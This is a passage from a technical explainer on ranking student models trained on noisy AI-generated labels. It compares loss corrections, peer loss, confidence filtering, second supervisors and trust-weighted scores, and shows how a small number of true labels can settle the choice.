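If the supervisor errs at random at a known rate e, agreement equals e + (1 − 2e) × accuracy. The developer can solve this for accuracy:

estimated accuracy = (agreement − e) / (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.3, the estimates are 117.5% for the middle checkpoint and 147.5% for the late one. Values above 100% show that the errors aren't random, but the late checkpoint still comes first. The formula can't change the order, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number.

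A correction can change the order if the supervisor's error rate differs between classes. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace the loss on each item with a combination of the losses against both possible labels. If the weak label is y and the other label is y′, the corrected loss is

[(1 − e(y′)) × loss against y − e(y) × loss against y′] / (1 − e(0) − e(1))

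where e(y) is the share of true class-y items that the supervisor mislabels. Averaged over the supervisor's random errors, this equals the loss against the true label.

In the earlier example of unequal noise, the supervisor mislabelled 40% of class 0 and none of class 1, and agreement favoured a candidate with 75% accuracy over one with 87.5%. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer 0, the correction gives:

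| Weak label | Student's answer | Corrected loss | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.67 | 28.5% of items | 18% of items |
| 0 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 41% | 53% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 29% | 17% |
| Average loss | | | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The averages equal the candidates' true error rates, so the developer now keeps the right candidate. This supervisor's 0 labels are always correct, so a student that contradicts one has certainly made a mistake. Its 1 labels are wrong two times in seven, so contradicting one carries a smaller penalty.

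Natarajan and colleagues prove that weighting the disagreements has the same effect. Here, a disagreement with a 0 label would count 0.7 and one with a 1 label 0.3. The developer doesn't need exact error rates, because any estimate that puts the error rate at least 7 points higher on class 0 than on class 1 ranks the two candidates correctly. But the developer still needs a source for that estimate, such as a small sample of true labels.

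The method also assumes that errors within a class are random, but errors on sarcastic messages aren't. The shop could lower the penalty for contradicting a "not a complaint" label, since its small model misses some complaints. But the penalty stays positive whatever the error rates, so a student that corrects the labels on 40 sarcastic messages still scores below an otherwise identical one that copies all 40 mistakes.

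### Subtracting chance agreement

Liu and Guo (2019), in *Peer Loss Functions*, avoid the need to know the error rates. They borrow from peer prediction, a family of methods for rewarding people for honest reports when nobody can check the answers. For each item, they compute the usual loss and then subtract the loss on a mismatched pair, made up of the student's answer to one random item and the weak label of another. As a held-out score, this becomes

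peer score = agreement − agreement on mismatched pairs

The second term is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the student and the supervisor use each label. In the unequal-noise example, the supervisor labels 70% of items "class 1". The first candidate does so for 42.5% of items and the second for 65%, so their chance agreements with the supervisor are 47% and 56%. The first candidate's peer score is 0.225 and the second's is 0.15, which ranks them correctly.

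Liu and Guo prove that if the weak labels' errors depend only on the true class, the student with the best peer score has the lowest sum of error rates on the two classes. That student is also the most accurate when the classes are equally common, but may not be otherwise. Suppose 10% of messages are complaints. One student mislabels 10% of complaints and 10% of other messages, so it is 90% accurate. Another mislabels 25% of complaints but only 1% of other messages, so it is 96.6% accurate. The first has the better peer score because its error rates add up to 20%, compared with 26% for the second. Giving the second term of the peer score a different weight fixes this, but the right weight again depends on the weak labels' error rates.

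Peer loss worked well in training experiments where the researchers flipped labels at random. On a small dataset called Splice, with 40% of each class flipped and the classes balanced, a network trained with peer loss reached 81.9% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for ordinary cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 with 40% errors, the gain was smaller, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

The theory doesn't cover mistakes that a student can learn, and the peer score doesn't remove the advantage of copying them. If the supervisor and both checkpoints answer "yes" half the time, chance agreement is 50% for both checkpoints. Their peer scores are then 0.27 and 0.39, so the late checkpoint keeps its entire 12-point lead. A student that copies its supervisor's mistakes about sarcasm matches the supervisor on particular messages, and subtracting the matches due to label frequencies doesn't remove those.

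### Scoring only confident labels

The developer could instead score candidates only on items where the supervisor is confident. If the supervisor is right on 70% of all items but 90% of the confident ones, a perfect student scores 90% instead of 70%, while a perfect copy still scores 100%. The advantage of copying falls from 30 percentage points to 10.

That may still not lead to the better choice. Suppose the supervisor is confident on half of the 1,000 items and right on 450 of those 500, but right on only 250 of the other 500. The two checkpoints might then compare as follows (the split is invented):

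| | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overrides, confident half | 10 | 5 |
| Harmful overrides, confident half | 20 | 10 |
| Agreement, confident half | 94% | 97% |
| Accuracy, confident half | 88% | 89% |
| Accuracy, other half | 78% | 65% |

The score ranks the checkpoints correctly on the items it covers, since the late one is slightly more accurate there. But it leaves out the other half of the items, where the middle checkpoint is 13 points better.

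A supervisor can also be confident and wrong, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues warn that measures based on a model's outputs often rate such errors as highly trustworthy. In their experiments, choosing training examples by confidence made little difference. A Qwen3-14B student trained on the most confident labels of a much smaller model reached 85.7% on general-knowledge questions, compared with 86.0% when trained on randomly chosen examples.

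Wang and colleagues tried to build cleaner validation sets with hand-designed rules, such as keeping items whose labels matched those of similar items. Their method uses a validation set to correct training labels, and it worked better with an unfiltered noisy set than with these filtered sets. With two of the three kinds of rule, it failed to correct any labels when 80% of the labels had symmetric noise or 40% had asymmetric noise. This evidence is indirect, since correcting labels is a different task from choosing a model, but it suggests that a cleaner-looking validation set isn't necessarily more useful.

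### Adding errors to the training labels

In *Hyperparameter Selection under Localized Label Noise via Corrupt Validation*, Inouye, Ravikumar and colleagues change the training labels and leave the validation labels as they are. They consider errors that occur in patches, where an item and its k nearest neighbours all get the same wrong label. Ordinary cross-validation can mislead here because a patch can include both training and validation items, so a model that learns the patch's wrong labels is rewarded for it.

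One remedy is to add further artificial patches of errors to the training labels, train a model with each set of hyperparameters, and score it against the unchanged validation labels. A model flexible enough to learn the real patches will probably learn the artificial ones too. The artificial errors don't appear in the validation labels, so learning them lowers the model's score.

On a yes-or-no task, let r be the share of items with real errors and s the share of labels that the developer flips. A model that learns every patch disagrees with the validation labels only on the artificial patches, so its agreement is 1 − s. A model that ignores all patches and learns the truth has an agreement of 1 − r, so it wins if s is larger than r. If r = 10%, the truthful model scores 90%. The model that learns every patch scores 100% when there is no artificial noise and 85% when s = 15%.

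This becomes difficult with a poor supervisor. If 30% of the weak labels are wrong, the developer has to flip more than 30% of them. If the flips are independent of the supervisor's errors, at most about 58% of the training labels will be right, and the student may no longer learn the task.

Inouye and colleagues report that their method chose better hyperparameters than standard approaches such as cross-validation, on both synthetic and real data. They introduced the label errors themselves, so the results don't show how well the method handles a language model's mistakes. To handle those well, the method would need artificial errors that are about as easy to learn as the real ones. A developer who added easier ones, such as errors on the longest prompts, could reject settings that would never have copied the supervisor.

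The method also works only for choosing between settings, not between checkpoints of a finished run, because it requires retraining every candidate on the altered labels.

### Using a second supervisor

A developer might train the student on one supervisor's labels and score it against another's. A student that is always right agrees with the second supervisor as often as that supervisor is right. A student that copies the first supervisor exactly agrees with the second as often as the two supervisors agree with each other. On yes-or-no tasks, the student that is always right therefore scores higher exactly when the second supervisor repeats fewer than half of the first one's mistakes.

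The condition is stricter for the middle and late checkpoints, because the middle one also makes more harmful overrides. If both supervisors are right on 70% of items, and the items on which the checkpoints differ are typical, the scores compare as follows:

| First supervisor's mistakes that the second repeats | Agreement between the supervisors | Middle checkpoint's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent errors) | 58% | 2.4 points |
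| 42% | 65% | 0 |
| 50% | 70% | −1.7 points |
| 60% | 76% | −3.8 points |
| 100% (the same supervisor) | 100% | −12 points |

Even with independent errors, the lead is only 2.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.1 points on 1,000 items. But a developer can measure how often the two supervisors agree (the middle column) without true labels. If both are right about 70% of the time and agree on more than 65% of items, the second supervisor won't help with a choice like this.

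Language models often share mistakes. Goel and colleagues measure this with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer when each samples its answer from its own predicted probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same average accuracy. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, whereas the error-consistency measure of Geirhos and colleagues counts them as agreement. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would. For two supervisors that give plain yes-or-no answers, the break-even row in the table corresponds to a CAPA of 0.17.

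Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the rise in shared mistakes among more capable models, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, and using a different architecture may not be enough to avoid it. Goel and colleagues warn that shared errors could also undermine panels of several AI judges. Two strong supervisors from different companies may therefore be a worse pair than expected, and hand-written rules might check a model's labels better than another model would.

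Choosing training data by agreement between two supervisors has also given mixed results. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students on either random examples or examples on which two weak models agreed. Selecting by agreement raised accuracy from 69.3% to 70.9% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 student, but lowered it from 83.8% to 82.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student.

### Weighting labels by how far to trust them

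If the developer could estimate the probability t that each weak label is right, the score could account for it. Herde and colleagues define a criterion for crowd labels that multiplies each validation item's loss by a weight. With this weighting, overriding a doubtful label lowers the score less, but the weights can't be negative, so an override can't raise the score.

The same estimate can reward correct overrides if we use it differently. On a yes-or-no task, the student gets t points for agreeing with the weak label and 1 − t points for disagreeing, where t is the estimated probability that the label is right. If t is accurate, the total is the number of items we should expect the student to get right. Overriding a label changes the score by 1 − 2t, so it raises the score when the label is more likely wrong than right.

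Suppose t averages 0.87 on labels that are right and 0.3 on labels that are wrong. The middle checkpoint gains 90 × 0.4 = 36 points from its 90 additional correct overrides and loses 30 × 0.74 = 22 points from its 30 additional harmful ones. It scores about 14 points higher than the late checkpoint over 1,000 items, so the developer chooses correctly. But if every estimate were 0.1 too high, the late checkpoint would score about 10 points higher.

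Uzunoğlu and colleagues have shown that such estimates can be quite good. Their trust function is a small neural network that reads the weak model's internal activations and predicts whether its answer is right. It learns this from a dataset with true labels, and the researchers then apply it to data without them. The second column shows how well it separates right labels from wrong ones (0.5 would be guessing):

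| Task | Separation (ROC AUC) | Average calibration error | Right labels among those kept for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.92 | 0.03 | 98% |
| Chess | 0.91 | 0.02 | 95% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.84 | 0.14 | 95% |
| Mathematics (OMNI-MATH) | 0.83 | 0.11 | 69% |

In training, filtering labels by trust worked much better than filtering by confidence. With trust filtering, the Qwen3-14B student reached 87.1% on the general-knowledge questions, about the same as with true labels (87.0%). But Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not use trust scores to choose between students. The calibration errors on the mathematics tasks are also about 0.1, the same size as the error that reversed the order in the example.

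The trust function still needs true labels from a similar task. It transferred well between sets of multiple-choice questions but became less reliable when the format changed, for instance to chess puzzles. A developer with a labelled dataset in the right format could also use that dataset to compare training settings directly. If the same trust function selects the training labels and scores the students, errors that it fails to detect will affect both the training and the scores.

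### Two worlds that look the same

Each of these adjustments relies on an assumption about where the supervisor makes mistakes, and unlabelled data can't always show whether the assumption is true. Li and Cai make this precise by adding a second supervisor to their coin-flip example. The first supervisor's answer is still 2u + z + v, and the second's is −2u + z − v. The student, which can't represent v, learns either 2u + z or −2u + z, depending on whose labels it trains on. The table gives mean squared distances:

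| | Student of the first supervisor | Student of the second supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from its own supervisor | 1 | 1 |
| Distance from the other supervisor | 17 | 17 |
| Error if the truth is ½u + v | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Error if the truth is −½u − v | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The developer can observe only the first two rows, where the students are tied, so any rule that doesn't use true labels must make the same choice in both worlds and be wrong in one of them. Training a student on the average of the two supervisors' labels gives an error of 2.25 in either world. The best mixture gives 5/8 of the weight to the better supervisor and has an error of 2. Li and Cai prove that no way of weighting the two supervisors without true labels can guarantee an average loss smaller than this difference of 0.25.

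The theory assumes squared error and a linear student, so that training on a mixture of labels gives the same mixture of the students trained on each set of labels. This holds for a linear output layer on a frozen model. It also holds for early stopping if training starts from zero and the stopping time doesn't depend on the labels. Choosing the stopping time by held-out agreement violates the second condition.

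The basic obstacle doesn't depend on linearity, though. If the true answers were the opposite of what we assumed on the items where the middle and late checkpoints differ, the late checkpoint would be the more accurate one, even though every input, weak label and prediction would stay the same.

A few true labels can settle the question. In the coin-flip example, the developer only has to find out whether the truth tends to rise or fall with u. With 25 randomly chosen true labels, a simple average gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. In general, to find the best mix of m supervisors, the developer has to estimate at most m − 1 such averages.

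Li and Cai also simulated deciding whether each of several students improves on its supervisor. When all the decisions depended on the same unknown quantity, it took about 100 true labels to get every decision right 90% of the time, whether there were 2 decisions or 256. When the decisions depended on unrelated quantities, it took 175 labels for 2 decisions and 749 for 256. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are probably closer to the first case, because they tend to differ on the same kinds of items.

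Which items get true labels also matters. If 4% of messages are sarcastic complaints, a random sample of 25 messages has a 36% chance of containing none. Bernhardt and colleagues propose choosing which validation labels people should recheck. When choosing between two checkpoints, the useful items are those on which they disagree. If the middle checkpoint makes every override that the late one makes, the two disagree on 120 of the 1,000 items, and the middle one is right on 90 of these. True labels for a random 25 of the 120 would identify the better checkpoint more than 99% of the time. A random 25 from the whole held-out set would include only three of the 120 on average.
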